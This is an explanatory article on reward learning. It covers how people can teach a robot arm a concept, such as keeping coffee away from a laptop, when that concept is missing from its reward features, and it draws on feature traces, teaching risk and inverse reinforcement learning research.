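# How people can teach a learning agent a concept its reward features lack

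## What does it mean for an agent to lack a concept?

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a robot, or a program that chooses actions) works out what a person wants from that person's demonstrations, corrections or answers. The agent stores the result as a reward, a number that rates each situation, and plans its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. In many systems, the designer decides in advance which aspects of a situation the reward can depend on. A person who cares about an aspect the designer left out can correct the agent for a long time without success, because the reward can't take that aspect into account until someone teaches the agent the missing concept.

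Much of the research uses robot arms. In one recurring example, an arm carries a cup of coffee across a table that has a laptop on it. The owner wants the cup to stay away from the laptop because coffee may spill. Suppose the arm's designer thought about the cup's height above the table and the distance left to travel, but not about laptops.

### States, features and weights

A state is a full description of the agent and its surroundings at one moment. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes the state of a seven-jointed arm with 27 numbers for the positions of its joints and the objects around it, plus the orientation of its hand. This is the raw state, meaning that nothing has yet been computed from it. A feature is a function inside the agent that takes a state and returns a single number, such as the height of the cup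 in metres. The agent's feature vocabulary is the set of features that its reward can use at a given time.

A concept is a property of states that a person has in mind and cares about, such as "close to the laptop". An agent lacks the concept when none of its features tracks that property across states. Its sensors may work well, and the laptop's coordinates may well be among the 27 numbers that describe each state, but the agent still needs a function that turns those coordinates into a value for "close to the laptop" and passes that value to the reward.

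The most common form of reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Here s is the state, φ(s) is the list of its feature values, and w is the list of reward weights. The size of a weight determines how much its feature counts, and its sign determines whether more of that feature raises or lowers the reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) illustrated the weights with highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, distance from the curb, speed and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. They remarked that they could both drive competently but did not believe they could write down the reward for driving well.

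In state A the coffee arm holds the cup over the laptop, and in state B it holds the cup over bare table, 60 centimetres from the laptop. Height and distance to the goal are the same in both states.

| | State A: over the laptop | State B: over bare table |
|---|---|---|
| Height above the table (m) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Distance to the goal (m) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward with weights (−1, −2) | −1.2 | −1.2 |
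| Reward with weights (−10, −1) | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Reward with weights (5, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

No choice of weights can give A and B different rewards. The difference between their rewards is w · (φ(A) − φ(B)), and every entry in the bracket is zero, so the difference is zero. A more elaborate formula does not help, because any function that receives the same inputs for A and B, as in the table, returns the same output. Bobu and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that the choice of features limits which rewards an agent can learn, even if a neural network combines the features.

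Adding a third feature lets the reward distinguish the two states. The same group used one equal to 0.3 metres minus the horizontal distance to the laptop, with a minimum of zero. It is 0.3 in state A and 0 in state B. With weights of (−1, −2, −10), the reward for state A drops to −4.2, while the reward for state B stays at −1.2.

Abbeel and Ng considered a true reward that the known features cannot fully express, which they wrote as w · φ(s) plus a leftover ε(s). They showed that their agent then does worse than the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest leftover (teaching risk is a later measure of a similar potential loss). They called this decline graceful, and it is when the leftovers are small. But in the coffee example, the owner's reward differs by 3 between A and B, while the two-feature reward must give both states the same value. It is therefore off by at least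 1.5 in one of them, more than height and distance together contribute in either state.

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, treat the gap as a misalignment between two representations: φ_H, the person's way of summing up a situation, and φ_R, the robot's. They score the fit as

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = − min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ · dim(φ_R)

The sum runs over situations, F is a linear map from the robot's features to the person's, and λ is a penalty for each additional feature. If φ_H is closeness to the laptop, its value is 0.3 in A and 0 in B. The two old features don't distinguish A from B, so any F must assign both the same value. The best such value, 0.15, leaves a total squared error of 0.045. Adding the laptop feature removes this error and adds one λ. The penalty matters because a designer could otherwise list every measurable thing in the room,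 and an agent with many irrelevant features easily learns coincidental patterns. Besides completeness and economy, the same paper calls for a representation that takes little human effort to acquire and that people can understand. Nobody can observe a person's φ_H directly, so the formula defines a target but gives no procedure for reaching it.

Other fields use the term "representational alignment" more broadly. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses it for how much the internal representations of any two information-processing systems, including brains, agree. Some of the research it surveys measures that agreement, some brings two representations into a shared space, and some tries to increase the agreement, as a person does when teaching a robot a concept.

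The person may also be the one who lacks a concept. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) uses small grid worlds in which a person who doesn't account for certain notches may be unable to reach one of the goals. A learner that assumes the person fully understands the notches may see them walk to the other goal and conclude that they value it more. The paper compares this learner with one that jointly infers the person's reward and their understanding of the notches.

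### How a person's behaviour sets the weights

Since people find weights hard to write down, they usually give the agent demonstrations, which are examples of the whole task done the way they want. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from these demonstrations by assuming that they score well under it. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for behaviour whose feature totals match the expert's on average. If the totals match, so do the rewards, whatever the true weights are, so the agent doesn't need to recover those weights. This guarantee covers only rewards that consist of the listed features. An arm can meet the algorithm's requirements by matching its owner's totals for height and distance, and may still carry the cup over the laptop.

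Real demonstrations are imperfect, and researchers allow for that with a model of the teacher that they call noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. A person tends to choose good trajectories and sometimes chooses worse ones, with a probability that falls off as the reward falls:

P(τ | w, β) = exp(β · R(τ)) / Σ exp(β · R(τ′))

A trajectory τ is a sequence of states, and R(τ) is the total reward along it. The sum in the denominator runs over all the trajectories τ′ the person could have chosen. β controls how closely the person's choices follow the reward. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best trajectory approaches 1.

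Suppose the owner can choose between two routes that agree in height and distance at every step and differ only in that one passes through state A and the other through state B. With the laptop feature and its weight of −10, the reward of the route through B is higher by 3. Its probability under the model is about 95 per cent at β = 1 and about 57 per cent at β = 0.1. The agent uses the formula in reverse to find the weights that make the demonstrations most probable, so a demonstration of the detour through B pushes the laptop weight down. Without the laptop feature, the two routes have equal reward and each has a probability of 50 per cent for every w and every β, so the owner's detour carries no information about the weights.

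### Three faults behind one symptom

An owner who sees the arm move the cup over the laptop cannot tell from the behaviour alone what is wrong. At least three things could be wrong, and they need different repairs.

The feature may be absent, as in the table above, and then only a new feature will help. An agent may notice the absence if it estimates β from each piece of human input instead of fixing it in advance. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes an arm that had features for efficiency, the table and the laptop. It was given a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup away from a person's body. No weighting of its features explained the demonstration, and the estimate settled on the lowest values of β. An agent with a rich set of features may miss the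 absence, because it may explain such input tolerably well and treat the rest as noise.

The feature may instead be present but have the wrong weight. If the laptop weight is −0.1 where it should be −10, hovering directly over the laptop lowers the reward by only 0.03. Being two centimetres nearer to the goal, at a weight of −2, raises it by 0.04, which outweighs the penalty. Ordinary feedback can correct this. When the owner pushes the arm aside, the agent compares the feature totals of the pushed trajectory with those of its plan and shifts the weights in the direction of the change. But the push can be ambiguous. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, observe that a drag away from the laptop also moves the arm relative to the table edge, lengthens its path and alters its posture, and the person could have meant any of these. A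 common safeguard, used by Bobu and colleagues in their 2022 experiments, is to update only the weight of the feature that changed most.

The feature may also be present, but the teaching data give little evidence of how much it matters. The owner may have concentrated on keeping the cup upright and let it pass the laptop at all sorts of distances, or the laptop may have stood in a far corner during every demonstration. The demonstrations look the same whether the owner overlooked the laptop or did not care about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) has the arm pick out features that vary widely across demonstrations, name the doubtful one in plain language and request new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, the learned reward improved on average only when the request came with that explanation. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026)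 instead has people choose between two trajectories. In simulation, its method beat the standard way of selecting such questions by 13 per cent on average after five questions. Both methods start from a list of candidate features, so neither can supply a concept missing from that list.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) divides the errors of a feature vocabulary in another way. The vocabulary may be incomplete, contain irrelevant features, or hold a feature at the wrong level of abstraction. The third error is easy to mistake for success. An owner who complains about coffee near the laptop probably minds it near any electronic device. A robot arm with a feature for laptops alone will behave well until a phone appears on the table. Its feature values are then the same whether it is near the phone or near nothing. The arm therefore lacked a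 feature for the owner's concept even before the phone appeared.

### Grounding a concept and weighting it

Teaching an absent concept therefore requires both grounding and weighting. Grounding links the concept's name to the states in which it holds, often by training a classifier or writing code. Weighting means finding out how much the person cares about the concept and whether they want it or want to avoid it. A laptop feature with a weight of zero doesn't change the arm's behaviour, however well grounded it is, and a badly grounded one with a large weight makes the arm avoid the wrong part of the table.

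In their 2022 paper, Bobu and colleagues explicitly separate teaching a feature from setting its weight, an approach they call divide and conquer. The person first teaches the feature by guiding the robot arm from states with more of the concept to states with less. Demonstrations or corrections then set the weight. When the gap becomes apparent during a task, the agent adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then sets the weight using the push it could not explain before. The researchers also rescale every taught feature to a common range, since a weight means little if one feature runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 1,000.

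*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing* makes the same division by having the agent alternate between revising the features with the weights fixed and revising the weights with the features fixed. It uses language to teach the features and demonstrations to teach the weights. "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" identifies what matters but not how far from the laptop the owner wants the coffee kept. "Stay even further away from the laptop" is mostly about the weight, and the paper acknowledges that its method ignores that part of the message. People mix both kinds of information in ordinary speech, so the division is less clear in practice than in the mathematics.

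### How researchers measure success

Researchers usually test concept teaching by writing down the true feature and the true reward, then checking how much of either the agent recovers. Some studies with real people do this too. In the 12-person study in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, participants corrected the robot according to a preference the experimenters had set, such as avoiding electronics while carrying coffee. These experiments measure how well a method conveys a preference that someone has already spelled out, but a person with a vaguer wish may be harder to learn from.

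The most direct measure is the taught feature's error. Bobu and colleagues (2022) randomly sampled 10,000 states from all those the arm could reach, many of them far from the teaching examples, and averaged the squared difference between the taught feature and the true one. They divided this average by the error of an untrained network, so 0 means perfect and 1.0 means no better than random.

If the concept is a yes-or-no matter, the taught feature can instead be judged by classification accuracy, the share of test states in which it gives the right answer. Accuracy can be misleading when the concept is rare. If 5 per cent of the reachable states are close to the laptop, a feature that returns "no" everywhere is right 95 per cent of the time. Precision (the share of flagged states that really are close) and recall (the share of close states that the feature flags) reveal this problem. Ngui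 and colleagues count a state as high-cost when its feature value is 0.4 or more, and summarise precision and recall over all possible cut-offs. They also use a rank correlation, which measures only how well the feature puts the states in the right order. The measures can give different results. In one of their tests, a network failed to learn the true values but still gave higher values to states directly over the laptop, a partial success that shows up in precision, recall and rank order.

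Reward accuracy measures how closely the whole learned reward matches the true one. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each state's reward when trajectories have equal length, doesn't change the best plan, so Bobu and colleagues rescale both rewards to run from 0 to 1 before taking the squared difference.

Behaviour quality is what the owner of the coffee arm would notice. The agent plans with the learned reward, and the researchers score the plan with the true one. A common summary is normalized reward:

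(R − R_worst) / (R_best − R_worst)

If the best possible trajectory earns −2, the worst earns −12 and the arm's earns −4, the score is 0.8. A high score does not prove that the arm has the concept. If the laptop is somewhere no sensible route would pass, an arm without any laptop feature still gets a perfect score. Papers also use the same name for different calculations. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing* scores the trajectory that the robot plans, whereas Merker and colleagues take the 20 trajectories that the learned reward ranks highest in a fixed pool and average their true reward, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable.

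## Why can more demonstrations of the task fail to supply the concept?

An owner who sees the arm carry coffee over the laptop may demonstrate the task again, more carefully and more often. If the agent's reward uses a fixed list of features, no number of demonstrations will let it express a concept missing from that list. If the reward is computed from the raw state, it can depend on the laptop's position, but it can also depend on everything else in the scene, so many different rewards will fit the same movements.

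### One demonstration, several explanations

Bobu and colleagues describe a single demonstration in which a person carries a cup around a laptop. The person may want to keep the cup away from the laptop, keep it upright, or follow curved paths in general. The demonstration scores well under a reward for any of these preferences.

Repeating the same detour around the laptop doesn't show the agent why the owner takes it. Suppose the agent starts with even odds between "avoid the laptop" and "prefer curved paths", and the detour is equally probable under both. Each detour multiplies both probabilities by the same number, so the odds are still even after ten demonstrations. Now suppose the owner moves the laptop to a far corner and carries the cup straight across. If the straight path has a probability of 0.9 under the first explanation and 0.1 under the second, the odds in favor of the first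 become 9 to 1 after one such demonstration and 81 to 1 after two.

Ngui and colleagues tested a confound of this kind by placing a laptop, which the robot needed to avoid, right beside a cup, which it did not. They taught the robot with short movements away from the laptop rather than demonstrations of a whole task, but the difficulty is the same. All four models they trained on the robot's movements gave high values to the area where the laptop and the cup had stood, and none tied the feature to the laptop. When the examples kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop away, one model learned a feature close to the true one.

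Confounds also affect robots that copy actions without learning a reward. In an experiment in *CUPID* (2025), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. Both motions were equally common in the demonstrations, but each appeared more often with one background colour. The researchers tested the robot against the white background, which had usually appeared with the horizontal pull. Their method traced the failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulling against white, and rebalancing the data by removing demonstrations raised the success rate to 84 per cent.

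Even if the agent knows exactly how the person would act in every state, some ambiguity about the reward remains. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain this by counting unknowns. With 100 states and 4 possible actions in each, a reward that depends on both has 400 values. The person's probabilities of choosing each action supply only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so 100 values remain free. The rewards that fit all produce the same behaviour in the setting where the agent watched the person, but they may produce different behaviour in another.

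### Teaching risk

If the agent has a fixed list of features, we can calculate its possible loss. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) assume a true reward w* · φ(s), where φ lists every feature the teacher cares about and the weights w* form a vector of length 1. The agent receives Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), where A is a matrix they call the agent's worldview. In the simplest case, A deletes some of the features, but it can also mix or rescale them.

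The agent looks for behaviour whose feature totals match the teacher's, as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does. Let μ_T be the teacher's average totals for the true features and μ_L the agent's, with later steps counting for less. The agent can compare only Aμ_T with Aμ_L, so it misses any difference v for which Av = 0. Mathematicians call the set of all such differences the kernel of A. The teaching risk is the largest change in true reward that a difference of length 1 in the kernel can make:

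ρ(A; w*) = max w* · v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

Suppose the coffee arm's owner cares about progress towards the goal and distance from the laptop, with weights (0.8, 0.6). The agent has only the first feature, so A = (1 0). It misses differences of the form (0, x). Of those with length 1, (0, 1) raises the reward most, so the risk is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

As an example of this risk, suppose that the pairs of totals the arm can achieve, with each total measured from its midpoint, fill a disc of radius 2.5. The best behaviour has totals (2, 1.5) and a true reward of 2.5. The owner demonstrates it, and the agent learns that the first total should be 2. The agent can then choose behaviour with totals (2, −1.5), which matches the demonstration exactly in the one feature the agent has but earns a true reward of only 0.7, 1.8 less than the best.

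The main theorem also covers imperfect matching. If ‖A(μ_T − μ_L)‖ < ε, then

|w* · (μ_T − μ_L)| < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) · diam μ(Π)

The left side is the gap in true reward between the teacher's behaviour and the agent's. On the right, diam μ(Π) is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two behaviours. σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales a difference perpendicular to the kernel. In the coffee example, σ(A) is 1 and the diameter is 5, so the loss is less than ε + 3.

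More demonstrations improve the agent's estimate of the teacher's totals in the features it already has, which can reduce ε. But they don't change A, so the second term is still 3 after a thousand demonstrations. When the risk is high, demonstrations alone therefore can't guarantee good behaviour in general, though the agent may still happen to choose it.

Demonstrating the task perfectly can be a poor choice. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five cells with rewards that rise from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. The agent's only feature indicates whether it is in the middle cell. The best behaviour is to go right and alternate between the last two cells. Going left and alternating between the first two gives the same total for that feature, so the agent may learn the worst behaviour from a perfect demonstration. A teacher who alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right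 earns less but limits how badly the agent can do. The mirror image of that behaviour, alternating between the middle cell and the one to its left, is still better than staying at the far left.

A missing feature also makes good demonstrations look like mistakes. In the disc example, the arm could have reached a first total of 2.5, but the owner stopped at 2. Haug and colleagues prove that whenever the risk is above zero, the truly best behaviour is suboptimal under every reward the agent can form, except the one that is zero everywhere. The proof requires the achievable totals to form a region with a smooth boundary, such as the disc. An agent that expects noisy teachers may then treat the owner's detour as a mistake.

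### What teaching a feature changes

Teaching a feature f adds a row to A, so the agent also receives f · φ(s). Every difference in the kernel must now satisfy one more equation, which means the risk can only fall or stay the same. If the owner teaches distance from the laptop, f = (0, 1), the risk drops from 0.6 to 0. By the theorem, the loss is then at most ε, and further demonstrations become useful again.

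Two features can both have zero risk and still give different limits on the loss. Suppose the owner teaches f = (1, 0.1), which depends mostly on progress and only slightly on the laptop. The risk is again 0, but σ(A) falls to about 0.07 and the limit on the loss rises to about 14ε, so the agent would have to match the teacher's totals far more precisely to get the same guarantee.

If the teacher could teach any feature, one lesson would always be enough, because the teacher could choose f = w*. The new feature would then be the true reward itself, and the risk would be 0 whatever the agent knew before. But a person who could hand over the reward would not need to teach concepts. Haug and colleagues therefore limit the teacher to a fixed, finite set of teachable features. This limit could represent the cost of sensors or, when the learner is a human, the need to keep features understandable.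 Their teacher still knows w* and A exactly, whereas the owner of a robot arm usually knows neither.

All the experiments were simulations on grids. In one set, a 20-by-20 grid had 100 features, one for each two-by-two block of cells, and the agents had random worldviews of different sizes. Performance varied less from agent to agent as the risk fell. Many agents did well even at fairly high risk, so the actual loss is often much smaller than the theorem's limit. High risk did less harm when the agent gave more weight to later rewards, because it then only needed to know of some distant good state, whereas an impatient agent had to find a good state quickly.

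They also tested a teacher that always chose the feature that reduced the risk most. On grids with a few very good cells and a few bad obstacles, it usually taught the agent about one of those cells first. With 70 random features, this teacher did consistently better than one that picked features at random. A third teacher, which simulated the agent's learning for every remaining feature and chose the one with the best result, did slightly better, but it took much longer and had to know the agent's learning algorithm.

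### Building features from demonstrations

Researchers had long tried to spare the teacher this work by having the agent construct new features from the demonstrations (more recently, some have used language models to propose them). In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2007) started with base features and added to them in repeated rounds. In each round, their program fitted weights to the current features, planned a path, trained a classifier to distinguish the states on its own path from those on the human's, and added the classifier's output as a new feature across the whole map.

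In one test, people drew routes on an aerial photograph. The base features were the grey-scale image, five blurred copies of it and a constant. Weighting these alone produced routes little better than straight lines. The first feature the program added was largely a road detector, although nobody had labelled a road. In another test, the program learned from 301 examples taken from several kilometres of remote-controlled driving. After a few rounds, it made smaller errors than a system that engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests, though it had started with the engineers' own feature maps.

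The method needs relevant base features, and irrelevant ones can overwhelm it. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed this on a simulated highway. The expert drove at an average speed of 2.41, while the boosted learner drove at 1.07, about the same as a learner that added no features. Levine and his colleagues suggested that the classifiers covered too little of the road because they compared only the expert's path with the current plan.

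Levine and colleagues' algorithm selects from a large collection of component features and joins them with "and". For instance, a driver who speeds except near police cares about a combination of speed and police presence that no weighted sum of the two can capture. On the same highway, the algorithm's average speed was 2.31, and its feature totals were much closer to the expert's. Levine and colleagues could reuse the learned reward in any new environment where the components were defined. But the method assumes near-optimal demonstrations, and Bobu and colleagues note that it doesn't suit continuous states such as a robot arm's positions.

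Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also used logical combinations, but treated their number and content as uncertain and favoured sparse ones. They tested the method on Objectworld, a grid with coloured objects placed at random. The reward is positive within three cells of the first colour and two cells of the second, negative near the first colour alone, and zero elsewhere. Their method explained the behaviour with 4 features, including the exact rule, while the 2010 algorithm needed 21. On 500 San Francisco taxi trips, their method predicted 48.7 per cent of the route by distance, compared with 32.9 per cent for the shortest path, and learned that drivers avoid hard left turns.

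Choi and Kim assume that an expert supplies every basic feature that might matter. The coffee arm shows why they need this assumption. Its two original features have the same values in states A and B, so any logical combination of them also has the same value in both. The agent can build "near the laptop while carrying coffee" by combining features only if it already has one that detects the laptop.

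### Deep inverse reinforcement learning

Deep inverse reinforcement learning uses a neural network as the reward, and the network can work from the raw state. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained such networks in four repeated steps. The network assigns a reward to every state. The program works out how a noisily rational agent would behave under that reward, and compares how often this agent would visit each state with how often the demonstrator did. It then adjusts the network to raise the reward of states that the demonstrator visited more often and lower it for states they visited less often:

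gradient = (μ_D − E[μ]) · ∂r/∂θ

Here μ_D is the demonstrator's visit counts, E[μ] is the agent's expected visit counts, r is the rewards and θ is the network's parameters. No one specifies which aspects of the state matter, so the network has to learn both the features and how to combine them from the same visit counts.

Wulfmeier and colleagues demonstrated this flexibility on Binaryworld, a grid where every cell is red or blue. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells in a three-by-three neighbourhood are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Choi and Kim's method did poorly because it would need 2⁹, or 512, logical combinations to describe the rule, while the network learned it with high accuracy. They also tested the network without the ready-made neighbourhood and distance features, and gave it only the objects or colours in each cell. The network then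 needed more demonstrations, but its performance approached that of a network with the ideal features.

A program produced the demonstrations in these tests, with 30 per cent random actions, so they took almost no effort to collect. Wulfmeier and colleagues expected the need for extra data to matter little for robots that collect it automatically. It matters more to an owner who has to guide an arm by hand. The arm's state is also much richer than a coloured grid, and Bobu and colleagues argue that each added dimension gives the network more ways to fit the same demonstrations. A reward that reproduces the demonstrated paths well may be wrong far from them. Bobu and colleagues usually obtained a more accurate reward on a robot arm by teaching the features separately.

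### When demonstrations are enough

Many varied demonstrations can still identify a simple concept. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) presents a method that gives similar rewards to states with similar measurements and learns which measurements matter. From 16 example paths of eight steps each in Objectworld, it learned a reward that performed as well as the true one. The learned reward also worked on new grids with the objects in other places, and the method still performed well when irrelevant colours were added.

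These conditions favoured the method. It was given the distances to the nearest object of each colour, so it only had to learn how to combine them. The objects were placed at random, so a wrong explanation was unlikely to fit every path. A small change in distance also usually left the reward unchanged. In Binaryworld, where recolouring one cell can turn a good state into a bad one, Wulfmeier and colleagues found that the same method needed many more demonstrations.

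Theory supports the emphasis on variety. Cao and colleagues prove that a person's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different degrees of patience, can determine the reward up to a constant. They assume that the agent knows the person's choice probabilities exactly and that the person's reward stays the same. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the learner choose the environments. If the learner can give actions any effects, a logarithmic number of experiments recovers as much of the reward as is theoretically possible. An owner can move the laptop between demonstrations but cannot change the kitchen's physics. Amin and Singh also treat the harder case in which only certain environments are available.

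Demonstrations from a variety of experts also have limits. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that no number of experts can fully determine the reward in environments with exogenous variables, which no one's actions affect, such as the weather. The reward that the agent recovers may still be good enough to act on in a new environment.

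The person also has to act on the concept while demonstrating, which is hard when several things need attention at once. In the 12-person study by Merker and colleagues, participants knew all four goals in advance, yet three more demonstrations without guidance changed the normalized reward by −0.018 on average. The robot already had all four features, so the extra demonstrations failed even to correct a weight, which is easier than supplying a missing feature.

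## How does a person teach a concept by moving the system from more of it to less?

A person can show the agent the missing concept alone, without demonstrating the whole task again. The owner of the coffee arm takes hold of it, places the cup directly above the laptop and moves it outwards until they no longer mind how close it is. This movement shows only that the cup was closest to the laptop at the start and then moved steadily farther away, not where the coffee should go.

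Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) proposed this kind of teaching in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*. They designed their method, FERL, for a robot that lacks one feature. Bobu and colleagues (2022) extended it to a robot that starts with no features.

### What the person does

A feature trace is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ along which the concept steadily decreases:

φ(sᵢ) ≥ φ(sⱼ) whenever i < j

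To teach the feature "close to the laptop", a person starts a trace with the arm above the laptop and moves it away. For height above the table, the trace starts high up and comes down to the table. To teach tilt, so that the arm can learn to keep a cup upright, the person starts with the cup upside down and turns it the right way up. To teach how much room to leave around someone, they start with the arm right in front of them and move it away, going further in front than to the sides, because people mind an arm in front of them more than one beside them.

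An agent could instead ask the person for numbers. If closeness is 0.3 metres minus the horizontal distance, a cup 0.12 metres from the laptop has a value of 0.18. Bobu and colleagues reject this option because the agent would need a very large set of values, and people are unreliable at putting numbers on what they want. To move the cup further from the laptop, the person only has to recognise which direction is "less", and a single movement ranks every state along it.

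The traces need to vary. Good traces for the laptop start at several heights and move away from it in several directions. If the laptop may later be somewhere else, the teacher also has to move it between traces. People can guide a small robot arm by hand, but a remote control or simulator may work better for a large one.

### From ordered states to a feature

FERL represents the new feature as a small neural network that takes the raw state and returns one number. The training program forms every possible pair of states within a trace and labels the earlier state as the one with more of the concept. It then uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons by imperfect judges, to turn the difference between two feature values into a probability:

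P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

The expression s ≻ s′ means that s has more of the concept than s′. If the network gives both states the same value, the probability is 0.5. If it gives them 0.8 and 0.3, the probability that the first has more is about 0.62. The ordering loss adds up the pairs:

L_ord = − Σ log P(s ≻ s′)

If the network gives the two states in a pair values of 0.8 and 0.3, the pair adds 0.47 to the loss when the earlier state has the higher value and 0.97 when the later state does. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss. If the owner's hand wobbles back towards the laptop for a moment, a few pairs will have the wrong label, but each pair is only one term in the total, so the correct pairs can outweigh them.

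The ordering loss doesn't connect one trace with another. Suppose one trace starts 10 centimetres above the laptop and another starts 40 centimetres above it. A network could give values from 0.9 down to 0.5 along the low trace and from 0.4 down to 0 along the high one. Every pair would be in the right order, but closeness would wrongly depend on height. A second loss therefore compares the starts of different traces with each other, and likewise the ends:

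L_equiv = − Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)]

A pair adds the least to L_equiv, about 1.39, when its two values are equal. A gap of 0.5 raises this to 1.45, and a gap of 1 raises it to 1.63. Bobu and colleagues also tried penalising the squared difference between the two values, but this gave worse results. The complete loss is L_ord + λL_equiv, where λ weights the second term. Because the ordering loss, L_ord, keeps falling as the gaps between ordered values widen, the program also rescales the network's output in each round of training.

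Traces determine the order of states better than the concept's exact value at each state. Within 30 centimetres of the laptop, "0.3 minus the distance in metres" and the square of that number put all states in the same order. After rescaling, both run from 1 at the laptop to 0 at the edge, but halfway out the first gives 0.5 and the second 0.25. The person's traces are compatible with both, so which one the network learns depends on its design and the details of its training.

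By default, the program assumes that every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest. Where that is impractical, the person can add a percentage for the start or the end. If a feature runs from 0 to 1 and the person says a trace starts at 60 per cent, the program adds the missing 0.4 to the network's value for that start before comparing it with the start of a full trace. The two then match if the network gives them values of 0.6 and 1. For an end, the program subtracts the stated percentage of the range. The 2021 version used ratings from 0 to 10 instead of percentages. The person has to estimate numbers again, but at most two per trace.

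### Why thousands of pairs are not thousands of answers

In the 2022 experiments, a trace contained 31 states on average. A trace of that length gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs, so ten give 4,650. (The 2021 paper reports an average of 39 states, which would give 741 ordered pairs per trace.) The ten starts form 45 equivalence pairs and the ten ends form another 45, for a total of 90. With so few equivalence pairs, training could produce a network whose start and end values varied widely from trace to trace. The researchers therefore entered each equivalence pair five times and multiplied its loss by ten, which brings the total weight of the 90 pairs close to that of the 4,650 ordered pairs.

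These 4,740 pairs contain far less evidence than 4,740 separate answers would. If the first state has more of the concept than the second, and the second has more than the third, the first must have more than the third. The 30 comparisons between neighbouring states in a trace therefore imply the other 435. Nine equalities link the ten starts and nine more link the ten ends, so across the ten traces, 318 pairs imply all the rest. Neighbouring states are also nearly identical, since 31 evenly spaced states on a 30-centimetre path are only a centimetre apart.

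All the pairs in a trace also share the same coincidences. If the owner moves the cup from the laptop straight to the right, each of the 465 pairs fits both "close to the laptop" and "far to the left". More pairs from the same path cannot separate these two explanations, but one trace to the left can, because every pair in it contradicts "far to the left". Bobu and colleagues make the same point about the table feature, for which ten copies of one trace are no more useful than one.

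### Setting the weight of the new feature

Traces don't indicate how much the person cares about the new feature, so they leave it without a weight. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes traces as purely supplementary because the system needs another kind of input to use the feature. FERL can take that input from corrections or demonstrations.

With corrections, the process starts when someone pushes the arm during a task. The program compares this push, a, with the most efficient push, a\*, that would have changed the known feature totals in the same way:

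β̂ ∝ 1 / (‖a‖² − ‖a\*‖²)

The result, β̂, measures how well the known features explain the push. If the owner shoves the arm sideways, away from the laptop, the arm's height and distance to the goal may hardly change. A very slight push could have had the same effect on those two features, so the difference in the denominator is large and β̂ is low. If β̂ falls below a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.1, the arm stops and the program requests traces.

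Once the network has learned the feature, the program returns to the original push. It spreads the push over the rest of the planned trajectory τ to get a smoothly altered trajectory τ_H, then updates the weights:

w_new = w + α(Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ))

Here Φ gives the feature totals along a trajectory, and α sets the size of the update. Suppose the laptop feature adds up to 1.2 along the plan and 0.2 along the altered trajectory. With α = 2, its weight goes from 0 to −2, and the arm replans. (The two papers print a minus sign and give unwanted features positive weights, which in effect applies the same rule to costs.)

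When the program learns from demonstrations, the person first teaches all the features, one at a time, and then demonstrates the task a few times. The program plans trajectories with its current weights, compares their average feature totals with those of the demonstrations, and shifts the weights by the difference. The researchers repeated this step 50 times. With three taught features, the program has only three weights to fit, whereas a neural network that computes the reward from the raw state has thousands of parameters.

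### Six features taught by experts

The researchers first tested traces from a teacher who knew how the algorithm worked. They used a Jaco arm with seven joints and taught it six features:

- height above the table
- tilt of the cup
- closeness to a laptop
- closeness to a laptop that stood in a new place during the test
- closeness to a person, with the arm keeping three times as far away in front as at the side
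- "between objects", which is high above either of two objects and somewhat lower on the line that joins them

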